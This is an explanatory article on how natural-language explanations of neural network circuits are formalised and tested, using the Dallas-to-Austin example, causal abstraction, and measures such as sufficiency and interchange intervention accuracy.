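# Scoring Natural-Language Explanations of Neural Network Circuits, and How Label Errors Compound

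## What a circuit explanation says and where it can be wrong

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the computation inside it as well as its behaviour. A circuit explanation is a written account of how several parts of a network work together to produce one behaviour. Researchers used to write these accounts by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that annotating the graph for a single prompt can take one to two hours. In 2026, several groups, including Patel, Zhang and Hu, gave the job to a language model. An account can read well and still be false, so the field has a greater need for ways to check these accounts as machines produce more of them.

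### Inside a transformer

The networks in question are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which it updates layer by layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the state of one token after layer *i* as

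*r*(*i*) = *r*(*i* − 1) + *a*(*i*) + *m*(*i*)

Here *r* is the residual stream, a running sum of everything the layers have added. The term *a* comes from the attention layer, whose attention heads move information between token positions. The term *m* comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which uses many neurons to process information within one position. A neuron's activation is the number it produces on a given input. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

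Neurons are awkward units for explaining a circuit because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore often train a second network, called a dictionary, to re-express the activations as features. A feature is a direction in the activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, and only a small fraction of features are active at any moment. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, by replacing its MLP neurons with a dictionary of 30 million features. Some researchers question whether a dictionary is necessary. On tests of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, Arora and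 colleagues found circuits of raw neurons about as small and accurate as circuits of features.

### Finding a circuit and explaining it

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. Its components, called nodes, may be attention heads, MLP layers, neurons, features or groups of features. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit built from features as a directed graph that connects the features causally responsible for an output.

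*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to draw such a graph, called an attribution graph, for a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, the input tokens, the likely output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for whatever the dictionary failed to reproduce. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the source's activation and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. The weights of the edges entering a feature add up to its total input, so the graph splits each feature's activity among its causes. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. An annotator then groups features with similar roles into a supernode and gives it one label,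 a short description of what the group does.

Localisation means picking out the components that matter, while explanation means saying what they do. As Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADAG*, a researcher who has found and verified a circuit still has to work out what role each node plays and whether the steps amount to an algorithm that a person would recognise. In the subject-verb agreement result, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of Llama's behaviour on the task, which localises the behaviour very well but doesn't explain what any of the neurons do. An entry such as "layer 23, neuron 8079" starts to explain something only once somebody labels it. That neuron matters when Llama answers questions about state capitals, and its label is *the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals*.

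Researchers test claims about circuits with interventions, which are deliberate changes to the network's activations. Ablation removes a node's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. Activation patching replaces an activation on one prompt with the activation from the same place in the network on another prompt, to see whether the output changes accordingly. Steering strengthens, weakens or reverses a node, or adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, and the rest of the computation then runs with that change.

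### The Dallas example

One example recurs throughout this literature. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have skipped the steps if it had simply memorised a similar sentence during training. Lindsey and colleagues computed the attribution graph, grouped its features by hand, and found a path that runs through Texas. Its main nodes are these:

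| Label | What the node responds to or promotes | Where its main arrow leads |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | the city in the prompt | Texas |
| Texas | the state, which the prompt never names | say Austin |
| capital | the word "capital" | say a capital |
| say a capital | an answer that is some capital city | say Austin |
| say Austin | the answer "Austin" | the output |

A one-sentence explanation of the circuit is that Haiku infers that Dallas is in Texas and combines Texas with the request for a capital to answer "Austin". This sentence can also be rewritten as variables and functions. Swapping the Texas features for California ones made Haiku answer "Sacramento". Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring model internals, ran similar steering tests on the example and called the results strong evidence for the explanation, but not proof.

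The boxes in such a diagram are partly the annotator's choice. When Arora and colleagues traced the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they obtained 257 neurons, kept 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into the five groups above and a sixth labelled "state". For the same question and model, the reference set in *ADAG* has eight groups, including "location" and "say a location".

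### Four possible faults

The account of Dallas could be wrong in four separate ways, and a test that catches one of them may miss the others completely.

The graph may omit something that matters, most obviously how attention patterns form, because Ameisen and colleagues hold those patterns fixed when they compute a graph. The graph then traces the information that moved between tokens but not why it moved. Sometimes that reason is the whole explanation. For example, when a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The model probably does this by searching for whatever followed the previous "Aunt", but the graph shows little more than that "Sally" appeared earlier. Neuronpedia has since featured the Dallas graph with interpretable attention components added.

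Gaps in the dictionary cause omissions too. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in garbled spelling, which it refused, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal began. A written explanation can also omit parts of a good graph. Haiku's graph for Dallas contains a shortcut alongside the two-step path, but the one-sentence account leaves out the shortcut. In 2026, Patel and colleagues found both kinds of omission when GPT-5 mini labelled the graphs of a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B, for 100 questions about capitals. GPT-5 mini produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In one of the remaining three, the pruned graph had no such feature, and in the other two, the feature was there but GPT-5 mini failed to group it.

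A node may carry the wrong label. Such errors are unusually easy to catch in arithmetic, because researchers can plot a feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly what it responds to. One feature in Haiku responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues had thought, from text examples alone, that it represented sums ending in 5, because of what came next in those texts. They had confused a step in the calculation with its result. Nobody can draw such a plot for "Texas" or for a refusal, so similar mistakes in ordinary language are much harder to notice.

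Part of the trouble is the evidence annotators use. They usually look at the texts on which a feature is most active and the tokens it directly promotes. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues object that both focus on the immediate surroundings of one token. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced what had activated them. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers.

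Whether a label is wrong also depends on which inputs the explanation covers, because a label error is a mismatch between the label and what the node does on those inputs. The "Dallas" group in Llama consists of two neurons, one described as "primarily Houston" and the other as "various Texas locations". Both descriptions may be fair summaries of what the neurons do across ordinary text, but "Dallas" is arguably the better label for explaining this one prompt, since that is the city in the prompt.

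An explanation can label two nodes correctly and still misdescribe the link between them. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) returned to the Dallas prompt with Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers, using a lens, a tool that decodes the vector at any layer and token into words. "Texas" becomes readable at the token "Dallas" from layer 6, and at the final token, "is", from layer 23. Across U.S. prompts of this form, swapping the state for a different one at the city token produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same swap at the final token did so in at most 8%, and on the Dallas prompt it made the model answer "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of Texas at the city token. If so, an explanation would be wrong to say that the model carries Texas to the end of the sentence and looks up the capital there.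 The failed swap is weaker evidence than the successful one, because the edit may have used an unsuitable direction at the final token; in their tests on simpler questions, the same type of direction steered poorly at that position. Still, the lens reading alone does not support an arrow from the later Texas to Austin.

A long path through a graph is also less reliable than a single edge. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside a language model and inside the more interpretable replacement model they use to draw their graphs, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies compounded over later layers.

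Finally, the account may hold on fewer inputs than its wording suggests, because an attribution graph describes a model's computation on a single prompt. In an overview of the field, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors compare such graphs to "execution traces" of a program. The graphs can show the steps from Dallas to Austin, but they do not directly show how a model stores facts in general. Selection makes the problem worse, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

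A reader of the sentence about Dallas will probably assume that it applies to Tampa and Zurich too. Gemma-3-4B-it answered only 25 of 46 such questions about U.S. cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. Most of its errors named the state or country instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa and "Switzerland" for Zurich. In 92% of the correct U.S. answers, the state became readable at the final token at an earlier layer than the capital. In 77% of the correct answers for other countries, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier, as one would expect from a memorised link between city and capital. Yet swapping the country at the city token redirected the answer in 98% of pairs, so the country does affect the answer. Perhaps the memorised link and the two-step route operate at once, as they seem to in Haiku, in which case the two-step account would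 be incomplete for foreign cities rather than false.

### Why a score for each label is not a score for the account

Ameisen and colleagues evaluate a graph on its interpretability (whether people can understand what its nodes mean), sufficiency (whether it is enough to account for the model's behaviour) and mechanistic faithfulness (whether the model really uses the mechanisms in it). Label scores give evidence about interpretability but not about the other two properties.

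A common way to score a label is to have a language model, called a simulator, read the label and predict how active the node will be on various texts, then compare the predictions with the real activations. This procedure scores each node separately, so one could reverse every arrow in the Dallas diagram, delete the "capital" branch, or extend the claim to every city in the world without changing the scores of the remaining labels. Patel and colleagues come close to demonstrating this. Their method had GPT-5 mini group features using descriptions of them, without information about which feature influenced which. Its groups did as well as human-made groups, or slightly better, on tests of whether a language model could match a label to its features and texts, which supports the labels but doesn't test the arrows.

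A label can also score well but miss the property that an account of the circuit needs. In one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer test model must complete the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", and three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The label "the word *digital*" describes them accurately and would help a simulator predict when they are active, but it omits what matters for the acronym, that the word begins with D. Ameisen and colleagues also found significant structure in their graphs even with imperfect labels for the more abstract features, so a low label score does not by itself make an account of a circuit wrong.

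## Turning a written account into a formal hypothesis

The one-sentence account of the Dallas example, in which Haiku infers the state and combines it with the request for a capital, is too vague for a test to refute. If a researcher suppresses the "Texas" features and the model answers "Albany", the result could count as a success because the answer changed and is still a state capital, or as a failure because nothing in the account explains a switch to New York. Lin (2025) got this answer from Gemma-2-2B and counted it in the account's favour in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog.

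To settle such a dispute beforehand, the writer has to turn the prose account into a formal hypothesis. This means listing the variables and the values each can take, giving a function for each step, and supplying an alignment map, which assigns every variable to particular components of the network. The writer also has to state which inputs the account covers, which interventions a tester may use, and what result would count against it.

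### Causal models and causal abstraction

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a structural causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a function for each variable, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the values of its direct causes. Running the model means setting the inputs and computing the other variables in order. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant, so that its causes no longer affect it, while leaving the other mechanisms unchanged.

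An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two to get an intermediate sum, *S*, and then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, the causal model has *S* = 4 and outputs 9. On 4, 5, 6, it has *S* = 9. Replacing the 4 in the first calculation with this 9 changes the output to 9 + 5 = 14. If the hypothesis also places *S* at a certain hidden unit, then copying that unit's activation from the second run into the first should make the real network output 14 too. This copying is called an interchange intervention. Researchers use it and a related method, causal scrubbing, to test such hypotheses.

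Causal abstraction is the general form of the requirement. Call the network *L* and the simpler causal model *H*. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*ω₍ᵢ₎)

Here *i* is an intervention on the network, ω(*i*) is the corresponding intervention on the causal model, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the model's variables. To get the left side, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the resulting activations with τ. To get the right side, the researcher translates the intervention with ω and runs the causal model. The two sides must match for every permitted intervention.

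The alignment map supplies τ and ω. In the simplest case, each variable gets its own set of units and a rule for converting their activations into one of its values. The rule can be less obvious than "the unit is on". Geiger and colleagues build a small network in which two hidden units compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). When the inputs match, both units are 0, and otherwise exactly one of them is positive. The variable "same or different" depends on whether the two units are equal, and one unit alone is not always enough to determine it.

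Trained networks are rarely that tidy. Geiger and colleagues describe one that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. No grouping of its units matched the obvious algorithm, which compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. They found a match when they rotated a layer's activation space and treated directions in it as the units. Researchers disagree about how flexible the map should be, because a more flexible map makes a match easier to find and so allows more claims about what a network represents.

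### The Dallas account as a model

The Dallas account needs two equations:

state = *f*(city)
answer = *g*(state)

with *f*(Dallas) = Texas, *f*(Oakland) = California, *g*(Texas) = Austin, *g*(California) = Sacramento, and so on. A complete version might look like this:

| Part of the hypothesis | Dallas version |
|---|---|
| Variables and values | city (one from each U.S. state), state (50 values), answer (50 capitals) |
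| Functions | *f* gives the state containing a city; *g* gives a state's capital |
| Alignment map | city: the "Dallas" supernode and its counterparts for other cities; state: "Texas" and its counterparts; answer: "say Austin" and its counterparts |
| Inputs | "Fact: the capital of the state containing [city] is", wherever the model answers correctly |
| Permitted interventions | replace the active state supernode with another state's, at a strength chosen beforehand |
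| Result against it | more than an agreed share of swaps fail to produce the inserted state's capital |

The California swap that Lindsey and colleagues ran on Haiku satisfies the condition, since the model answered "Sacramento", which is *g*(California). But that is only one of the 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible swaps among the 50 states.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested all 2,450 pairs on Gemma-2-2B, using supernodes that a rule-based program had grouped and labelled. When they changed the city, state and answer supernodes together at one standard strength, the model gave the intended capital in 31.4% of pairs. When they searched for the best strength and combination of supernodes for each pair, this rose to 72.8%. Random sets of features reached only 0.7% with a search over strengths, so the labels clearly correspond to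 something real. However, neither percentage is a score for the hypothesis in the table. A swap that succeeds by changing only the "say Austin" supernode is evidence about the answer variable, and it would succeed even if the model never worked out the state. The list of permitted interventions therefore has to be set before the results are known.

Writing the account as a formal hypothesis also shows what the prose left unspecified. The annotator of the Dallas graph labelled a supernode for only one state, Texas, but the state variable requires fifty, one for each state. Lindsey and colleagues found the California features only by tracing a second prompt, about Oakland.

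The equation answer = *g*(state) omits the word "capital". The omission doesn't matter if every prompt asks for a capital, but when Lin suppressed the "capital" supernode, the model answered "Texas". The fuller equation is answer = *g*(state, request), though how the variables connect is still open to dispute. Lin sketches the hypothesis as a single chain, Dallas → Texas → capital → Austin, whereas Lindsey and colleagues draw "Texas" and "capital" as separate inputs to the answer. If the chain were right, suppressing "Dallas" should weaken everything after it. In Haiku, suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, as expected if the inputs are separate.

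There is also no direct arrow from city to answer, so the equations predict that the answer will stay "Austin" if a researcher holds the state at Texas and changes the city to Oakland. This prediction isn't obvious from the prose, and it is probably too strong for Haiku, whose graph includes a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The author could add the city as another input to *g*, but the model would then be compatible with almost any result unless the author also specified how strong the shortcut is.

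The state variable has fifty values, and none of them is "no state". Suppressing Texas without putting another state in its place therefore has no counterpart in the causal model, and the hypothesis makes no prediction about it. The "Albany" result shows that the "Texas" supernode matters to the answer, but it doesn't test whether *g* is right.

### Three readings of "Texas"

The table above assumes that the label "Texas" means the supernode holds the value of the state. The label could mean at least two other things, and they lead to different predictions.

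| Reading of "Texas" | Formal version | Replace it with California's features | Double its activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the state | holds the value of the state, which later steps use | "Sacramento" | "Austin" becomes more likely |
| Detects Texas-related text | is active when the text concerns Texas; no claim about later steps | "Austin", if nothing later uses it | no change, if nothing later uses it |
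| Promotes the word "Texas" | raises the score of "Texas" as the next word | "California" becomes more likely | "Texas" becomes more likely, at the expense of "Austin" |

For the supernodes in the middle of the Dallas circuit, the evidence favours the state reading. Haiku answered "Sacramento" after the swap. In Gemma-2-2B, Patel and colleagues found that doubling the supernode for the intermediate state or country raised the probability of the correct capital and zeroing the supernode lowered it, including on prompts the model had initially answered wrongly. Neither the detector reading nor the promoter reading predicts these results.

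However, other nodes in the same network can fit the promoter reading. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's program produced a supernode called "Texas" and a separate one called "Say (Texas)". It tells the two apart by running each feature on several related prompts and noting where its activation peaks. One feature peaked on "is" in the original prompt, so it looked like a detector for that word. On the other prompts it also peaked on "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", and the program labelled it "Say (capital)". The promoter reading of the final token position also predicts the failed swap in Gemma-3-4B-it, where Zahedi and colleagues edited that token and got "California" instead of "Sacramento".

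Geiger and colleagues give conditions that help separate the readings. For part of a system to represent something, it must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. A detector needs to meet only the first condition. Texarkana, Arkansas, a city on the Texas border, could provide an example of misrepresentation. If a prompt about it activated the Texas supernode and the model answered "Austin", the state reading would explain the mistake.

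The usual simulator score for a label tests only the detector reading. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues partly avoid this problem by writing two descriptions of every supernode, one for the input tokens that activate it and one for the outputs it raises or lowers. The two descriptions can differ a lot in quality. For the Llama supernode called "state", human descriptions predicted the input side with a correlation of 0.93 but the output side with a correlation of only 0.48. For "Texas", the correlations were 0.93 and 0.95.

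### Who is being tested

The translator has to choose one of these readings, and the choice can determine the result. If the translator picks the promoter reading and the swap produces "Sacramento", the formal hypothesis fails even though the written account may be right.

Translation also discards detail. Lindsey and colleagues call their own feature labels "very rough interpretations", and a variable with fifty clean values can't represent a feature that responds mostly to Texas and a little to Oklahoma. The translator also has to add detail, because the written account mentions one city and one capital, but the functions need an entry for every state. The translator must decide, for example, whether *g*(Florida) is Tallahassee or whatever capital the model associates with Florida. A determined translator could make any account fit the network by writing exceptions into the functions. Geiger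 and colleagues discuss a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input. An algorithm that includes the exception fits perfectly, but the simpler one may still be the better explanation, partly because it lets one describe the odd case as an error.

A knowledgeable translator can also make an account look better than it is. Anyone who knows the fifty capitals, including any current language model, could turn "the model looks up the answer in stages" into the equations above. The resulting hypothesis might pass every test, but much of the credit would belong to the translator. A language-model agent that designs the validation plan can make an account look better in the same way.

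One remedy is to keep the translation rule fixed and give it a scrambled account. Birardi and Paulo did something close to this with a public human-made graph of the Dallas prompt. They tried to redirect prompts about the 49 other states to "Austin", using a program that chose which features to amplify by their labels. This worked for 38 states with the human labels and 40 with the automatic labels. When they shuffled the human labels among the same 22 features, it worked for none. A program that follows labels literally can't repair a bad account, so the drop suggests that the successes depended on the content of the labels. The drop may overstate this dependence, because the features amplified under the shuffled labels had, on average, less than a third as much influence in the graph as those amplified under the correct human labels. The same control would be even more useful for a language-model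 translator, because if its score stayed high with scrambled labels, it must have been filling in the answers itself.

It also helps to translate the account before looking at the results. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they could not choose a reading of "Texas" to suit the outcome.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

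Several 2026 papers argue that researchers in this field routinely claim more than their tests support. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether a feature is active when the text concerns Texas. The middle rung covers interventions, such as whether changing the feature changes the answer. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a particular case, such as whether this prompt would have produced a different answer under a change that nobody made. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one.

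By this standard, an automatically generated label ranks lowest. The evidence usually shows that the description predicts when a feature is active on new text, but people conclude that the feature corresponds to the concept in the description. Circuits do somewhat better, since ablating one shows that it affects behaviour on the prompts tested. But ablation doesn't show that the circuit is the only mechanism, or that it will matter on other prompts.

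The top rung fits neural networks a little awkwardly, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a feature edited, while nobody can rerun a patient's history with a different treatment. But rerunning the prompt doesn't establish what the edited feature means, so its label can still be wrong.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify three things that correspond closely to the parts of a formal hypothesis. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, for instance the share of state swaps that produce the right capital. The intervention class is the set of changes needed to measure that quantity, and the equivalence class is the set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. They contrast this with "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers judge methods by their results on measurable tasks and worry less about whether an explanation is true.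 They don't reject that approach, but they argue that causal analysis is how a user can tell when success on one task should carry over to another.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that a result can look strong and still mislead. Eftekharizadeh told models that an expert had chosen a certain wrong answer, which made three models pick that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. He then tested whether a model uses this hint again when it later explains its choice. In the most promising case, a direction in the activations predicted the hint almost perfectly (R² = 0.95), and moving the activations along it affected the explanation more than moving them along a random direction of matched geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which answer the hint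 had named.

The proposed standard is to subtract the effect of such a control and count only what remains, with the control and the decision rule chosen before anyone sees the test results. If the difference disappears, Eftekharizadeh calls the claim "not established" rather than "false", because the model might use the hint through some other pathway. This caution suits a claim that a model uses some information *somewhere*. The formal Dallas hypothesis is easier to refute because its alignment map specifies where. If a well-executed swap at the "Texas" supernode fails, that counts against the hypothesis, though the vaguer claim that the model works out the state could still be true.

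*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what happens after publication. It cites two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study later found both partly correct but impossible to compare because their methods differed. The paper proposes, among other things, an auditing system that traces every claim to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on. For the Dallas account, the system would record that the link from Texas to Austin depends on the California swap and on the assumption that "Texas" represents the state. If someone overturned that assumption, readers could immediately see which claims depended on it. Lan and colleagues leave the detailed rules to the research community and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

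### Replacing the algorithm with a short specification

All of this requires an investigator to write a complete algorithm before studying the network that supposedly runs it, and for many behaviours nobody can. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) argues that the algorithm is mostly unnecessary. The standard test only compares the network's answer after an intervention with the algorithm's answer and does not check the algorithm's internal steps, so an investigator could state the expected answer instead.

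Their replacement, a semantic program, has two parts. The outcome library lists one possible answer for each value of the variable, and the transport rule gives the answer that should follow an intervention. In one example, a multiple-choice question asks about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A and the correct answer, brown, in second place. The variable is the position of the correct option, and the program doesn't have to include an account of how the model finds it. The library is the four labels in order. If another question has its correct option in fourth place, copying that position into the coconut question should change the answer from C to A.

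The model's own probabilities supply the rest. Suppose it gives C a probability of 0.70 and each other label 0.05. The library then captures 0.85 of the total, and within the library the second position gets 0.70 / 0.85 = 0.82. Training searches for a small set of directions in the activations that carries the variable. If *P* projects onto those directions, the edited activation is

*h*(new) = *P* *h*(source) + (*I* − *P*) *h*(base)

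so the edit copies the chosen directions from the source prompt and keeps everything else from the base prompt. Training adjusts *P* until the edited model gives the answers that the program specifies.

Distributed alignment search, the established alternative, learns its directions from pairs of prompts whose expected answers come from an executable algorithm. Muratore and Mathis's method matched or beat it in ten of twelve comparisons on the main tasks of a public benchmark, at the best layer for each method, and trailed by about a point in the other two. The two methods performed about equally well with equal data and training. Muratore and Mathis's method did worse on RAVEL, a set of questions about the attributes of entities such as cities.

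The specification has a clear advantage on natural science questions, for which nobody can write a short algorithm. Muratore and Mathis copied the model's choice from one question to another and checked whether the second answer matched it. Where the model had got the first question wrong, the second answer matched the model's actual choice in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 72.1% when they had trained on the correct answers. *g*(Florida) can also be filled in this way, with the model's own answer, right or wrong.

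The shortcut is still hard to apply to some variables. Writing the library for the carry in an addition problem requires solving the problem, and an abstract variable may have no obvious list of answers. Muratore and Mathis also acknowledge that more than one set of directions may pass, and that an edit can change the output through a pathway unrelated to the intended variable.

The larger drawback for checking a written account is that the method searches for a place where the intervention works. An annotator who labels a supernode "Texas" has made a claim about a particular place, and that claim could be false even if the search succeeds somewhere else. The short specification also leaves out the order of the steps. For the Dallas prompt, the library would be the fifty capitals and the rule would be to give the source prompt's capital. Copying either the state or the finished answer from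 the Oakland prompt should produce "Sacramento", so the specification can't distinguish "Texas" from "say Austin". A source prompt that asked for the postal abbreviation of the state containing Oakland would distinguish them, because copying the state should still produce "Sacramento", while copying the answer should produce "CA". But an investigator would be unlikely to think of that prompt without already having in mind a model in which the state comes before the answer.

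## Testing the hypothesis by replacing activations

Once a written account has been turned into a formal hypothesis, a researcher can replace some of the network's activations and check whether the output responds as the hypothesis predicts. The established tests differ in how much of the hypothesis they use. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only its list of components, while interchange intervention accuracy also uses its variables and functions. Causal scrubbing goes further and replaces every activation that the hypothesis implies could vary without affecting the behaviour.

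### Whether the named components matter

Sufficiency is the share of a behaviour that the named components account for, and comprehensiveness is the share that disappears when a researcher removes them. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) applies both measures to circuit explanations, some of them written by a language model.

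The task was indirect object identification, a standard test case in the field. The model was GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure its success by the logit difference (LD), which is its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had already explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. One class, the name movers, copies the right name to the output.

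Mahale swapped the two names to make a corrupted prompt. He then copied one head's activation at a time from the original run into the corrupted run and recorded how much of the original logit difference came back. The separate effects of the top six heads added up to 61.4%. He scored an explanation that cites these six heads as follows:

sufficiency = (sum of the cited heads' contributions) / LD(original)

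comprehensiveness = 1 − LD(cited heads ablated) / LD(original)

The table gives the averages over 50 prompts and, for comparison, includes two other ways of choosing heads. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two measures.

| Heads cited | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the largest effects | 100% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Chosen by attention pattern | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
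| Six at random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

Mahale attributes the gap between 100% and 22% to backup mechanisms, meaning other heads that take over when the usual ones are missing. That is plausible for this circuit, but the random heads are a problem because they nearly tie on F1, and removing them did more damage than removing the six heads said to matter most.

The perfect sufficiency score is also hard to reconcile with the 61.4%. The average logit difference was 3.36 on the original prompts and −3.53 on the corrupted ones. The gap is 6.89, and 61.4% of that gap is about 4.2, which is more than 3.36. If the formula's contributions are these same effects and the ratio is capped at 100%, that would explain why every prompt scored exactly 100%. In any case, adding up separate effects is not the same as running the model with only those six heads intact.

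Both measures use only the list of heads, so an explanation that called the name movers "name suppressors" would get the same scores. Mahale scored the wording separately, and the language model's explanations got 99% for quality, compared with 60% for a fill-in-the-blanks template. But none of the five quality criteria tests whether the stated reason is true. They cover whether the text names specific heads, gives attention percentages, states the prediction, and mentions each of the two people.

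Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such percentages with statistical tests. They treated a circuit as a set of edges between attention heads and MLP layers, and tested whether it has three properties that researchers usually want a circuit to have:

- **Equivalence.** On random inputs, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. The tolerance was ten percentage points either side of half.
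- **Independence.** With the circuit knocked out, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the tester has added to the circuit for comparison.

Two circuits in models compiled from programs passed all three tests. The other four circuits came from trained models. The one for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuit for indirect objects and the one that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year passed none of the tests.

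The circuits for indirect objects and later years were still significantly more faithful to the full model than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. They failed the minimality test because they had more edges than they needed. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the later-year circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

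Shi and colleagues also found a reason to distrust comprehensiveness scores, which may depend heavily on how the researcher knocks out edges. One common method is to replace the activation an edge carries with the activation from a similar prompt in which the key words differ. When they did this for the same two circuits, knocking out the entire model had less impact than knocking out the circuit alone. The effect disappeared when they set activations to zero instead.

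These tests are best at exposing omissions. If a circuit can't reproduce the behaviour, or the behaviour survives without it, the account is probably incomplete. Versions that test edges can also reveal a missing or unnecessary link. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) extends the idea to whole paths from input to output and shows which paths are responsible when a claim fails. However, none of these tests can detect a wrong label, and they provide little evidence about inputs outside the test set. Shi and colleagues note that the circuits are not robust even to changes in the experimental setup.

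### Interchange intervention accuracy

To test a label, a researcher needs a prediction that depends on it. An interchange intervention provides one, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions in which the network and the causal model give the same answer. For a hypothesis with one intermediate variable, it is

IIA = (1 / *n*²) × Σ [ *N*(*b*, *s*) = *H*(*b*, *s*) ]

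where the sum runs over every ordered pair from a set of *n* prompts. In the terms of *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), *b* is the base, the prompt on which the network runs, and *s* is the source, the prompt that supplies the new activation. *N*(*b*, *s*) is the network's answer after the swap, and *H*(*b*, *s*) is the causal model's answer after the corresponding swap. The bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives the general formula for *k* variables, each with its own source, which averages over *n*^(*k*+1) combinations.

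We can test the Dallas hypothesis with three prompts, about Dallas, Oakland and Chicago, by swapping the activations thought to represent the state between them. The observed answers in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Base | Source | State inserted | Predicted answer | Observed answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Oakland | California | Sacramento | Sacramento | 1 |
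| Dallas | Chicago | Illinois | Springfield | Illinois | 0 |
| Oakland | Dallas | Texas | Austin | Austin | 1 |
| Oakland | Chicago | Illinois | Springfield | Springfield | 1 |
| Chicago | Dallas | Texas | Austin | Austin | 1 |
| Chicago | Oakland | California | Sacramento | Springfield | 0 |

Four of the six swaps match, or 67%. The formula also counts the three pairs in which the base and source are the same prompt. The swap changes nothing in those pairs, so they match as long as the model answers the plain question correctly, and the official score is 7/9, or 78%.

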